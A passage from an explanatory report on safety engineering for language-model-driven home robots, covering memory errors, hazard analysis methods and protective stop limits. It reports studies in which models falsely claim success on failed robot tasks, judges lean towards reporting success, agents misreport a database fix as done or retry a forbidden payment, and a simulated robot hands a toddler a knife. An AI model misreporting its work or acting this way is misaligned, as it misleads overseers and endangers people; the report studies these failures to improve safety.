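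Checking individual actions helped only a little. A robot can place every domino without dropping it and still leave the gaps too wide. When the team added automatic checks of each grasp and placement, Claude claimed success in 81.2% of its failed runs, down from 87.5%. Automatic retries lowered this to 75.0%, but only 2 of 32 corrections fixed a failed grasp, and overall success did not improve.

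The figures on false claims come from simulation. In a total of 650 runs on a real robot arm, the same two models succeeded only 39.4% and 56.9% of the time, so a real robot may have more failures to misreport.

### The evidence that judges lean towards success

Vision-language judges tend to report success on ambiguous images, according to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics*, which cites *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026). In that study, 13 models judged 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. Twelve of the 14 collections of recordings came from real robots.

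Each model's score is its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it judges correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 0.77, but no model exceeded 0.60 on assembly tasks where success depends on fine details of contact, such as whether a peg is fully in its hole.

These scores show that the judges are unreliable, but not whether they more often mistake failures for successes or successes for failures. The evidence for a bias towards success comes mainly from the reasoning of one model, Gemma-4-31B-it. In one case, a robot dropped an apple while moving it to a bowl, but the model wrote that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl. In another, the model's reasoning left open whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening, but the model still reported success.

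Navasardyan and colleagues read only a small share of the errors, without a fixed procedure, and warn that this part of their analysis has no statistical support. Two of their specialised detectors are strongly biased towards reporting failure, and one labelled 28 of 30 successful attempts as failures. Gemini detected 12 of the failures in a set of 30 recordings of failed attempts in one run and 17 in another. This fits a bias towards success, but the sample is small.

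The original evidence is therefore weaker than the general claim based on it. The counts in *RUIBench* support the claim better, although they concern models judging their own work. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) reports another exception, in which a simulated robot run by the model InternVL3.5-38B reached its goal in 399 episodes but never reported this in 201 of them, and usually kept moving around instead. A robot that doesn't recognize that it has reached its goal may keep acting and undo the result.

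Training a judge specifically for this task can help on familiar equipment. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% balanced accuracy on 268 new recordings from one model of robot arm. But when Navasardyan and colleagues compared five specialised detectors with the models they were trained from, using recordings from many sources, all five did worse than the originals. A robot maker would need to test such a judge on its own robot, in the rooms where people will use it.

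### Agents that confirm their own errors

The studies in this part tested text and software agents, which have no body. They show how an agent can use one mistake to justify the next.

*Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) calls one version of this the self-confirmation trap. In its example, an agent tries to pay for a booking change with travel certificates, which the rules forbid. When the payment fails, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try the same forbidden payment again. A robot could make a similar mistake if it blamed a melted tray on a clumsy release and stored advice to lower the next one more gently.

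In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly answer questions using a few records from a store, and added each answer to the store as a new record. When 90% of the records were false at the start, the store usually ended up either mostly false or largely cleaned up. Only 3.6% of 220 runs ended between these outcomes, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. The model was more likely to copy a false answer when more of the records it retrieved were false.

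Adding correct records early did more good than adding the same number late. A rule that stored only consistent answers backfired because most records were already false. It favoured the false ones and left every model's store about 99% false. The researchers picked records at random in the test, and picking them differently changed the results a lot, so the percentages won't carry over to a robot.

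A similar rule can help when memory starts out mostly right. In *ConsistencyGate*, Zhang and Li (2026) had a model rate five times how well the evidence supported each new claim, and stored the claim only if the average rating was at least 0.7 out of 1. In two tests based on real conversations, half of the test claims were false. The rule reduced the share of stored claims that were false to 34.1% and 36.7%, though in one test it also rejected 42% of the true claims. The researchers had put the correct facts in memory beforehand, so the model could compare new claims with them. This kind of check depends on the accuracy of the old records, and a robot can do better by looking at the object again.

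The new observation also has to come at the right time. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested software agents repairing a database fault while a hidden program restored it about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed because a test had succeeded just before the fault returned. Without the hidden program, all 17 reports were correct. Like the robot at 08:00, the agents made a correct observation but stopped checking too soon.

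Robot experiments have covered parts of how sensing, plans and memory pass errors to one another, including the effects of stale records and false reports of success. Nobody appears to have followed one wrong record on a physical robot through a plan and an action to the next wrong record.

### Calculation 1: the chance of at least one error

Suppose each step of a job has a chance $p$ of an error, and errors are independent, so that one doesn't affect the chance of another. The chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is:

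$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each step independently has an assumed 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 9.6% over 10 steps, 63.4% over 100 and 99.3% over 500. A robot that seems reliable in a short demonstration could therefore make an error almost every day, though most errors would be harmless.

A persistent robot's errors are not independent, because its steps share a memory. Suppose 100 steps all rely on one record that has a 1% chance of being wrong, and nothing else can go wrong. The chance of at least one error is then 1%, compared with 63.4% if each step had an independent 1% chance of error. The average is one error per 100 steps in both cases, but if the shared record is wrong, all 100 steps are wrong.

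Errors can also make later errors more likely, as with the false records that Chen, Chen and colleagues' models copied. Short tests can be misleading as a result of such dependence between steps. Without a record of progress, the real arm that moved cubes onto a target succeeded in all ten trials with one repetition but failed all ten with five, because it had no way to keep count. Treating the repetitions as independent would have predicted almost no failures with five.

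### Calculation 2: how many decisions a wrong record affects

A rough estimate of the number of decisions that a wrong record affects is its rate of use multiplied by its lifetime:

$$D = u \times L$$

Here $u$ is how often the planner uses the record and $L$ is how long it stays wrong before the robot corrects or deletes it. Suppose the planner uses the hob entry four times an hour:

| Time until correction | Decisions affected, on average |
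|---|---|
| 6 hours | 24 |
| 15 minutes | 1 |
| 1 minute | 0.07 |

In the last row, only about one in 15 wrong records would affect any decision. Many of the affected decisions would do no harm, but in the tray case a single one was enough to cause it.

The estimate leaves out any further wrong records that the first one causes. If each of those 24 decisions has more than a 1 in 24 chance of writing another wrong record that lasts as long and gets as much use, each wrong record leads to more than one new one on average, and the errors will tend to multiply until something outside the loop corrects them. Shortening the lifetime to 15 minutes leaves only one decision per record that could write another, so it reduces both the direct effect of an error and its chance of spreading.

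### Where persistence lowers the risk

The same loop can also pass on corrections. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) tested software agents that store a lesson after repairing a mistake. Of the repaired mistakes, 67.3% stayed repaired through a third encounter with the task, compared with 42.9% for agents that only retried.

Robots also need memory to know when to stop. *MEM* (2026) notes that a robot without a short video memory may lose track of how long it has been wiping a surface and get stuck there. *MessyMem* (2026), the system behind the three-hour run of 25 simulated kitchen tasks, reached 80.0% task progress, 28.9 percentage points more than the best competing memory system. However, it learns mainly from the robot's own actions, so it might remember that a drawer is locked but miss that a person has turned on the hob.

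The comparison below takes a single model call that answers a person's question and a robot that acts on its own stored goals and records:

| Aspect | Bounded inference | Persistent robot | Lower risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | Seconds, then nothing keeps running | Hours or days, often with nobody watching | Bounded inference |
| Reversibility | A person can discard the answer before acting on it | The robot may spill, break or burn something before anyone notices | Bounded inference |
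| Spread of errors | The error stays in one answer unless someone passes it on | One wrong record can affect many plans and produce further wrong records | Bounded inference |
| Predictability before deployment | Testers can repeat the same input many times | Behaviour also depends on events, records and wear that don't exist yet | Bounded inference |
| Ability to correct mistakes | The model never sees the result, and the next call can repeat the mistake | The robot can look again, repair the damage and store the lesson | Persistent robot, if it checks results |
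| Hazards out of view | The model has only the input it received | The robot can remember a pan on the hob while it works at the sink | Persistent robot, if its records are current |
| Changes after the first look | The model can't detect them | The robot can see a child come in and change its plan | Persistent robot, if it reacts in time |
| Repeated or unfinished work | The model has no record of earlier steps | The robot can avoid pouring a second glass or leaving a tap running | Persistent robot, if it records results and not attempts |

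## Finding hazards when the robot's plans are not known in advance

The tray accident is easy to prevent once someone has described it, by making the robot check the hob. But a robot maker has to foresee such accidents without knowing which plans the robot will make.

### The usual process for machines

Designers of machinery generally follow ISO 12100, an international standard on assessing and reducing risk. In a draft of a new edition, ISO (2025) sets out the process in five steps:

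1. Set the limits of the machine, including who will use it, for what, where and for how long, and how people are likely to misuse it.
2. Identify the hazards and the situations that expose people to them.
3. Estimate the risk in each situation.
4. Decide whether the risk needs reducing.
5. Remove the hazard or reduce the risk, then assess the machine again.

In the risk estimate, the probability of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how often a dangerous event occurs, and whether people can avoid the harm. The draft warns designers not to treat a lack of past accidents as a sign of low risk, which matters for a new kind of robot with little history.

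Designers have to reduce risk in a fixed order. They first change the design, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings and instructions only for the risk that remains. For a kitchen robot, the designer would make the arm lighter before adding an automatic stop, and would do both before relying on a manual that tells parents to keep toddlers away.

According to IBF Solutions' *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, standards bodies rejected this draft and an earlier one, and a third went out for comment in August 2026. The 2010 edition was still in force then, and the basic process is the same in both.

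### Why a list of tasks is not enough

The draft requires designers to look for hazards by listing every task that people perform with the machine. The minimum list has 15 entries, such as loading the machine, clearing a jam and cleaning. This works well for a traditional factory arm, because a programmer has already fixed what the arm itself will do. The kitchen robot's planner, however, decides at 08:25 to put a tray on the hob, an action that nobody had listed.

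Listing every possible plan isn't realistic either. The simulated robot in IS-Bench, the household test with hidden hazards, had 18 skills, which give $18^{10}$, or about 3.6 trillion, ten-step sequences before counting the objects involved. Most of these sequences make no sense, but nobody could sort through them to find the ones that do. Even a complete list wouldn't separate safe plans from dangerous ones, because putting the tray on the hob is harmless at 08:10 and dangerous at 08:25.

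A designer also can't estimate risk without knowing the robot's plans, because how often a dangerous event occurs depends on how often the robot tries the task that can cause it.

The draft mentions AI in the limits of use, which can cover the type of training data, and in the list of malfunctions, which includes AI that changes its own behaviour in unintended ways. The tray accident fits neither well, because the model's weights stayed the same and the memory stored and retrieved the hob entry as its designers intended.

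### Three places to start looking

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers ask how each part of a machine could fail and what would happen next. For the kitchen robot, they would find that a worn gripper motor could make it drop a pan, or that a dirty lens could keep it from seeing a person. They would probably miss the tray accident, because no part failed.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that many accidents in systems with a lot of software happen because the software requirements are incomplete. One of their examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Its landing legs were known to produce false touchdown signals as they unfolded, but the requirements didn't mention this. In their account, the software treated such a signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

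Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from commands. The analyst asks when a command would be dangerous, and then why the software or person in control might give it anyway. One common reason is that the controller's information doesn't match the real world.

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarises its nine main clauses, which run from specification and design to monitoring vehicles in use. The Uber test car in Tempe is a clear example of such harm, because its software was designed to ignore the pedestrian's earlier positions. The same approach suits robots, such as the one that failed to recognise a blue office chair even though its camera worked properly. *Embodied AI in Action* (2026),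 a report from an engineering congress, cites the standard in its discussion of robots and vehicles.

| Method | Starts from | Would find in the kitchen | Could overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMEA | A part that fails | A gripper that loses power and drops a pan | The tray on the hot hob, because nothing broke |
| STPA | A command that is dangerous in some situation | The tray on the hot hob, as the result of an outdated belief | How a fire would spread, because its diagrams leave out physical layout |
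| ISO 21448 | A situation that exceeds the system's abilities | A vision model that misreads a knob in bright glare | A motor that burns out, because it concerns systems that work as designed |

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They are the method's main advocates, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

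Older methods can also find a stale record if the right guideword is added. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guidewords such as "more", "less" and "other than" to each part of a design. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) suggests adding "erroneous but credible" for autonomous systems. A team that applied this guideword to the robot's memory would soon come to an entry like "hob off".

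### STPA on one command

Suppose the planner can tell a skill to place an object on a surface. An STPA of this command has four steps.

**Define what must not happen.** The losses to prevent are an injury to a person and damage to the home. The analyst then lists the states of the robot and its surroundings that could cause them. Leveson and Thomas call these states "hazards", but their meaning is narrower than the one in ISO 12100, so "dangerous states" is clearer here:

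- **A:** Something that can melt or burn touches a hot surface.
- **B:** An object falls, spills or breaks near a person.
- **C:** The arm or an object it is holding presses on a person.

The analysis includes a diagram of who controls what. The owner gives the planner goals, the planner sends commands to the skill, and the skill moves the arm through the low-level controller. Camera images, gripper readings and status messages go back to the planner. The planner also receives records from memory, so some of its feedback may be hours old.

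The analyst lists the ways a command can lead to danger. The controller can give it when it shouldn't, fail to give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Each entry has to describe the real situation in the kitchen, even if the robot's records differ.

| Problem with the command | Situation that makes it dangerous | State |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it shouldn't be | The object is a plastic tray and the surface is a hot hob | A |
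| Given with the wrong position | Half of the pan's base would stick out over the edge | B |
| Not given | The robot is holding a pan of hot oil and its grip is slipping | B |
| Given too early | Someone's hand is still on the chosen spot | C |
| Given too late | A toddler has reached the robot while it is still holding a hot pan | B |
| Given in the wrong order | A tea towel is still on the hot hob when the pan goes down | A |
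| Stopped too soon | The planner cancels with the pan half on the worktop, and the gripper opens | B |
| Continued too long | The arm keeps pushing down after a glass has touched the table | B |

**Explain how it could happen.** The tray could end up on the hot hob for several reasons:

- The entry "hob off" was true at 08:00, no camera faced the knobs at 08:20, and the harness supplied the entry at 08:25 without checking its age.
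- Glare hid a knob at 08:00, so the entry was false from the start.
- The planner received an image that showed the knob turned on, but didn't use it.
- Someone turned the hob off a minute ago, so the knobs are at zero but the plate is still hot.
- The planner chose the worktop, but the skill misjudged the position and lowered the tray onto the hob.

The stale record follows the same pattern as the Mars lander crash. In a set of teaching slides, Thomas (2024) traces the crash from false feedback to a wrong belief, then to a dangerous command and the loss of the lander. The robot's feedback was true when it arrived, but by 08:25 its belief was just as wrong.

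Checking the knobs again would have prevented the accident at 08:25, but it wouldn't protect the tray from a plate that is still hot after being turned off, which needs a different remedy. An analyst is more likely to notice this case if the table describes the surface as "a hot hob" rather than "a hob that is on".

#### From a dangerous command to a test

To turn the first row of the table into a requirement, the analyst reverses it: the robot must not place a heat-sensitive object on a hot surface. A tester also needs to know what counts as hot and how recent the robot's information has to be. Hawkins and colleagues recommend sentence templates that make such requirements less ambiguous. With example numbers, the requirements might be:

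- **For the whole robot:** When the robot places a heat-sensitive object, it shall not let the object touch a surface above 50 °C.
- **For the harness:** When the planner commands such a placement, the harness shall block it unless a sensor has measured the surface temperature in the last 2 seconds and found it to be 50 °C or below.
- **For a sensor fault:** If the temperature reading is missing, then the harness shall treat the surface as hot.

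A real manufacturer would have to justify these numbers, for example from the melting points of common plastics and how fast a plate heats up.

A tester can now store "hob off" in the robot's memory, heat the plate and ask the robot to put the tray on it. The tests should include a plate that is off but still hot, and a covered temperature sensor. They should also include a cold plate, because a robot that refuses every placement would pass the other tests but be useless.

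Refusing can also be dangerous. If the rule applied to every object, a robot with a broken temperature sensor could never put down a pan of hot oil, so the requirements cover only heat-sensitive objects. This is the "not given" case in the table. The robot also needs at least one heatproof place to put a hot pan in an emergency.

#### How much work this takes

*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) estimates that a small system with 20 commands can produce 80 dangerous versions of those commands and 320 explanations. At the same ratio, a robot with 18 skills would produce 72 dangerous versions and 288 explanations. Reviewing them would be a lot of work but feasible for a team, unlike reviewing 3.6 trillion plans.

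Analysing commands separately saves work, but it can miss hazards that depend on the order of steps. To find that heating a pot before filling it is dangerous, for example, an analyst must treat the earlier command as part of the situation in which the later one is carried out.

### Limits that make the analysis finite

Even one command can be dangerous in a huge number of situations, so makers restrict where and how the robot may work. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is meant to operate safely its operational design domain.

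Suppose a robot could place 30 kinds of objects on 12 surfaces, and the people nearby could be nobody, only adults, or a group that includes a child. That gives 30 × 12 × 3 = 1,080 combinations. If the maker allows only ten kinds of cold, unbreakable objects and four surfaces away from the hob, and the robot doesn't work near children, 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 combinations remain, few enough for engineers to test all of them on a real robot.

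The categories have to be detailed enough to capture differences that affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues describe an office robot whose limits include walls but not their material, although a lidar may not detect a translucent wall. "People" can also be too broad a category, because a collision that bruises an adult could break a small child's bones. But every extra distinction multiplies the number of combinations, and too many make the analysis impossible to finish.

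The ISO draft's time limits cover how long the machine and its parts should last and how often they need servicing. For a persistent robot, it would make sense for the maker to also set how old a record may be before the robot stops acting on it, and how long a standing goal may run before someone has to confirm it.

Limits work only if the robot can detect when it is about to cross them. It often has to rely on an indirect measurement or a safety margin. In examples from Hawkins and colleagues, a car that must not drive itself in very heavy rain uses the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as a sign of such rain, and a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h sets its limit at 12 km/h. A robot that must not work near children could treat every person as a child until it has good evidence that they are an adult.

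A robot with a fault may need tighter limits. If a driverless shuttle loses its long-range sensors, it can still take its passengers to a safe place at low speed. A kitchen robot with a broken temperature sensor could keep tidying the table but stay away from the hob.

### SACE: the real world and the robot's belief

Hawkins and colleagues work at the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy. Their SACE process has eight stages, and the findings from any stage can send the team back to an earlier one:

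1. Define what the robot may do by itself and under which conditions.
2. Find the scenarios in which its decisions could cause harm.
3. Define how it has to behave to be safe in those scenarios.
4. Turn this into requirements for each part of the robot.
5. Check that the design can meet the requirements.
6. Look for dangerous failures that the design itself introduces.
7. Plan for situations outside the robot's limits.
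8. Verify the finished robot.

(The results go into a safety case, the structured argument that the robot is safe enough for its stated use.)

The second stage is especially useful for a robot with memory. The team breaks each scenario into steps and marks the points where the robot has to make a decision. For each decision, they compare the real state of the surroundings with the robot's belief and go through the available options. For the tray, part of the table might look like this:

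| Real hob | Robot's belief | Decision | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot | Hot | Put the tray on the worktop | Safe |
| Hot | Hot | Put the tray on the hob | Melted plastic, possibly a fire |
| Hot | Cool | Put the tray on the hob | Melted plastic, possibly a fire |
| Cool | Hot | Put the tray on the worktop | Safe |
| Cool | Cool | Put the tray on the hob | Safe until someone turns the hob on |

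A team that thinks only about memory errors can easily miss the second row. A planner can have the right information and still choose badly, as when Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in a simulation.

The team describes the dangerous scenario without mentioning what the robot believes, as STPA also requires. For example, the team might write that the robot is putting away a tray, the hob is hot, and the robot puts the tray on the hob. A requirement based on this description also covers wrong beliefs whose causes nobody has thought of yet.

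SACE can't guarantee a complete list of hazards because, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can describe every scenario in a complex, open environment such as a city street. They also assume that someone else has decided what "sufficiently safe" means, which is difficult in practice. When the UK's Law Commission asked the public how safe a self-driving car should be compared with a human driver, none of its three options won a majority.

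For a persistent robot, the most serious gap is that SACE's activities take place before the robot goes into use, when its memory is nearly empty and the records that will shape its plans don't exist yet.

### Applications to learned and language-model planners

There is little published evidence on how well these methods work on planners built on language models. The robot safety survey *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot into four layers and finds that STPA work has focused on the lowest two, which cover hardware and system software. Planning belongs to the layer above. Research on humanoids has a similar emphasis. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviews 121 studies and finds that most concentrated on physical safety.

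One way to deal with unknown tasks is to analyse each one when it arrives. SafeGate, the system in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), does this before the robot makes a plan. In the first of its six stages, a language model receives the user's command, a description of the scene, a profile of the user and a list of the robot's abilities. It then checks for physical, psychological, operational and consequential hazards at the level of the task, the environment and the user, which gives 12 combinations for every command.

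In the kitchen at 08:25, SafeGate would have no new command to analyse, because the robot is following a standing goal that its owner may have set weeks earlier. And if the scene description came from the robot's memory, it would still show the hob as off. To catch the tray accident, SafeGate would have to analyse the planner's own steps, using a fresh observation of the hob.

*RL-STPA* (2026) adapts STPA to neural networks that learn to control a machine by trial and error. The steps of STPA correspond to designed parts in a conventional system, so an analyst has to reinterpret them for a trained network. A planner built on a language model poses a similar difficulty. An analyst can still list the dangerous commands, because whether a command is dangerous depends on the kitchen, not the network. Explaining why the planner would give one is harder, because there are no written decision rules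 to inspect.

STPA also covers the people who control a robot. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to an assistive robot in breast screening, notes that analysts look for missing or delayed information and for mistaken beliefs about what the system is doing. For example, the owner of a home robot might press the stop button from the next room without knowing that the robot is holding hot oil.

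Language models can do some of the analysis. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) reports that they were effective at working through a checklist of ways a command can go wrong, leaving people to review the results. But tools that use these models can introduce their own errors. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to one such tool and finds several possible problems, including unlogged model calls, instructions that change between runs, and a report released before its errors are resolved. Someone could also steer the analysis by tampering with the system description.

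The planner and the analysis tool may also miss the same hazards, particularly if they use the same model. On IS-Bench, GPT-4o's main weakness was in finding hazards nobody had pointed out. If a model overlooks a bottle of oil on the hob when it plans, it may also leave the bottle out of the hazard analysis.

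## Protective functions that do not rely on the planner

Protective functions reduce the danger of the robot's arm hitting someone, even when the planner and the hazard analysis have both overlooked a different hazard, such as a bottle of oil on the hob. They need to know only how far away a person is, how fast the robot is moving and how hard it is pressing, and they work in the same way whatever job the robot is doing.

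### Why these limits sit below the planner

Suppose a toddler runs into the kitchen while the robot's arm is swinging a pan towards the worktop. The planner may need several seconds to choose its next step, and it may choose badly. A protective stop can start braking the arm within a fraction of a second, because the program that triggers it only compares a few live sensor readings with fixed limits.

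Separate hardware and software have advantages besides speed. Engineers can examine and test every rule in a small program, which nobody can do for a neural network with billions of weights. The program also stays the same when the robot maker installs a new planner. If it reads only live sensor data, outdated records can't affect it.

The two kinds of software must also meet very different standards of reliability. China's first national standards for humanoids require them to grasp rigid objects successfully in at least 90% of attempts, according to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), an interview in Beijing Daily (北京日报). A robot that fails to grasp one object in ten may still be useful, but a stop function that failed that often would be unacceptable.

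Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes how the company arrived at this separation. The third generation of its humanoid, Digit, at first had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added an external safety controller, but this created a new hazard because the robot could fall if it lost communication with the controller. Later robots carried an onboard safety programmable logic controller (PLC), a small dedicated industrial computer that can step in when the main control software has a bug or makes a bad decision.

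ISO 10218-2, the second part of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), distinguishes normal, protective and emergency stops. The robot's ordinary software makes a normal stop, a safety function triggers a protective stop, and a person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button. An owner who shouts "stop" may get only a normal stop, because the request goes through the ordinary software.

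A separate function also has to stay switched on. The test car in Tempe had a factory-fitted emergency brake that didn't depend on Uber's software, but Uber had disabled it.

### Performance levels

Separate hardware can fail too. A performance level limits how often a safety function may fail dangerously, meaning that it wouldn't work when needed. The levels are defined in ISO 13849-1, a standard for safety-related control systems, and run from a to e, with e the strictest. Level d corresponds to between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* gives as 0.00001 to 0.0001 percent.

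For one robot running nonstop, that is one dangerous failure every 114 to 1,140 years. If 7,000 humanoids, about as many as suppliers sold in 2025, ran nonstop for a year, a level d function would fail dangerously between 6 and 61 times across the fleet. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because a failure can cause harm only if someone needs the function before the robot detects the fault or a technician repairs it.

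A performance level belongs to one function, so "a level d robot" is a misleading description. Any function that people rely on to prevent an injury needs a level:

| Safety function | Example of a dangerous failure |
|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Someone presses the button and the arm keeps moving |
| Protective stop | A person comes too close and the robot doesn't brake |
| Speed limit monitoring | The arm exceeds its limit near a person and nothing intervenes |
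| Monitored standstill | A stopped arm starts to move while someone is reaching past it |
| Restart interlock | The robot resumes by itself while a person is still in the way |
| Force limiting | The arm keeps pressing after it has reached the limit |

The performance level required of a safety function depends on the risk. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the new ISO 13482, bases it on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether people could avoid it. Both this draft and ISO 10218-2 have a mandatory annex on the performance of safety functions. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required performance level d by default. According to The Robot Report, Agility gives the same level for the safety functions on the PLC of its Digit robot.

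A good operating record can't confirm such a level. If a safety function had worked for 65,000 hours, the total that Agility's robots have logged, without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/65,000, or 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour (at 95% confidence). That is 46 times the highest rate allowed at level d. Engineers therefore calculate the level from the failure rates of components, the number of independent channels and how well the system detects its own faults.

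The calculation also leaves out missed detections that happen when no component has failed. For example, a camera and its computer may both work properly while the vision model doesn't recognise a crouching person. A robot maker has to measure these missed detections separately.

### How much distance a moving robot needs

Speed and separation monitoring keeps the robot far enough from people to stop before touching them. The robot may move quickly when nobody is near, but it slows down as someone approaches and makes a protective stop if the distance becomes too short.

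ISO/TS 15066, a specification from 2016, gave a formula for the minimum distance $S_p$. ISO has since moved most of that specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, which has a mandatory annex on separation distance. The formula in the specification is:

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r$$

Suppose a robot is moving towards a person at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then brakes evenly for 0.4 seconds:

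| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $S_h$ | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × 0.5 s = 0.80 m |
| $S_r$ | Distance the robot covers before it starts braking | 1 m/s × 0.1 s = 0.10 m |
| $S_s$ | Distance the robot covers while braking | 0.20 m |
| $C$ | How far a hand or arm can reach towards the robot before the sensor detects it | 0.20 m |
| $Z_d$ | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.10 m |
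| $Z_r$ | Possible error in the robot's own position | 0.05 m |
| $S_p$ | Minimum distance | 1.45 m |

The walking speed of 1.6 m/s is the usual value when the robot doesn't measure the person's speed. The other numbers are assumptions. More than half of the distance comes from the person's movement, so even a slow robot has to stop quickly.

The same formula shows why the planner can't be in charge of the stop:

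| Case | Reaction time | Braking time | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot at 1 m/s, separate safety function | 0.1 s | 0.4 s | 1.45 m |
| Robot at 0.5 m/s, separate safety function | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.93 m |
| Robot at 1 m/s, planner decides when to stop | 5.8 s | 0.4 s | 16.3 m |

The 5.8 seconds is Claude Fable's average response time in RT-Safe. A distance of 16 m is longer than most kitchens. The 0.5 m/s in the second row is the top speed the Chinese standards recommend near people, according to 北京日报.

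The formula's usual numbers don't fit children well. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the distance in the first row to 2.15 m. The draft for service robots requires makers to consider whether the figures in ISO 13855, the standard on how fast people approach machines, suit the robot's users, especially elderly people and children.

In a small kitchen, people will often be closer than 1.45 m to the robot, so a robot that only monitored distance would spend much of its time stopped. To work there, it also has to be safe when it touches someone.

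### How hard a robot may press

Power and force limiting lets the robot touch a person but limits the force and pressure on the body. Engineers distinguish a brief impact, where the person can recoil, from clamping, where the robot traps part of the body against something solid. The limits for clamping are lower because the load lasts longer.

Force alone predicts injury poorly, because a small contact area concentrates it. For clamping, ISO/TS 15066 limited force on the chest to 140 N and pressure on the breastbone to 120 N/cm². A robot's padded forearm pressing with 140 N over 20 cm² produces 7 N/cm². The corner of a baking tray pressing with the same force over 0.5 cm² produces 280 N/cm², more than twice the pressure limit.

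For a brief impact on the chest, the specification allowed twice as much force, 280 N. It also gave a way to turn a force limit into a speed limit:

$$v_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}},\qquad \mu=\left(\frac{1}{m_H}+\frac{1}{m_R}\right)^{-1}$$

Here $k$ is the stiffness of the body part, $m_H$ is its effective mass and $m_R$ is the robot's effective mass. With the specification's values for the chest (25,000 N/m and 40 kg), an arm with an effective mass of 7 kg may move at up to 0.73 m/s. If a 65 kg humanoid walked into someone with its whole mass behind the contact, the limit would be 0.36 m/s. This estimate is rough because the formula describes robot arms and padding would soften the contact, but it suggests that a humanoid's collisions aren't always harmless at a walking speed of 0.5 m/s.

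These limits come from research on adults, and ISO assumes that the people near an industrial robot are working adults. A force that causes an adult pain but no injury may injure a toddler. The annex on contact limits in ISO 10218-2 is also guidance, while the annex on separation distance is mandatory.

A robot's safety depends as much on what it is holding as on how it moves. An arm that moves gently may still be dangerous if it is holding a knife rather than a sponge. ISO 10218-2 avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application, including the tool and the object, can be safe for working with people.

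Stopping a robot doesn't always end the harm. An arm that halts while pressing someone's hand against a worktop can keep the hand trapped. ISO 10218-2 therefore covers moving a robot without drive power, and the service-robot draft covers moving one in an emergency.

### Stopping a robot that can fall

Cutting the power is often a good way to make a fixed factory arm safe, because brakes can hold its joints in place, but it may be the most dangerous option for a humanoid. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, the draft of ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

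If a stiff robot of height $h$ toppled like a falling pole, its head would hit the floor at $\sqrt{3gh}$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot 1.75 m tall, that is about 7.2 m/s. A real robot would fold at its joints and probably land more slowly, but its speed would still far exceed the limits for contact. It could also fall on someone up to 1.75 m away. In the earlier example, a robot that stopped 1.45 m from a person and then lost power could still hit them. A separation distance for a humanoid should therefore include the space it could fall into.

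Engineers divide stops into three categories. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A category 1 stop slows the robot down under power and then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* describes for Digit. A category 2 stop leaves the power on. For a balancing robot, a category 1 stop is safe only if the robot reaches a pose it can hold without power before the power is cut.

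| Response | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power at once | Ends powered movement fastest | The robot falls with whatever it is carrying |
| Stop under power and stay standing | Quick, and needs little space | The robot falls if its battery, sensors or balance control fail |
| Sit down, then cut the power | Leaves the robot low and well supported | Takes time and space, and moving legs can trap someone |
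| Kneel down, then cut the power | Lowers the robot, possibly with less movement than sitting | The robot may still tip over, depending on how its weight rests on its knees |

The best choice depends on the load and on who is nearby. A robot carrying an empty box should probably get low before a person reaches it. If it is carrying a pan of hot oil, it may do better to stand still and lower the pan slowly, because dropping quickly to its knees could spill the oil at the height of a toddler's face.

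Engineers also lack an agreed way to measure such a robot's stability. A group studying humanoid standards for the engineering association IEEE called for stability metrics, test methods and standards for how robots respond to a fall, according to The Robot Report.

### What Agility has shown with the Digit 5

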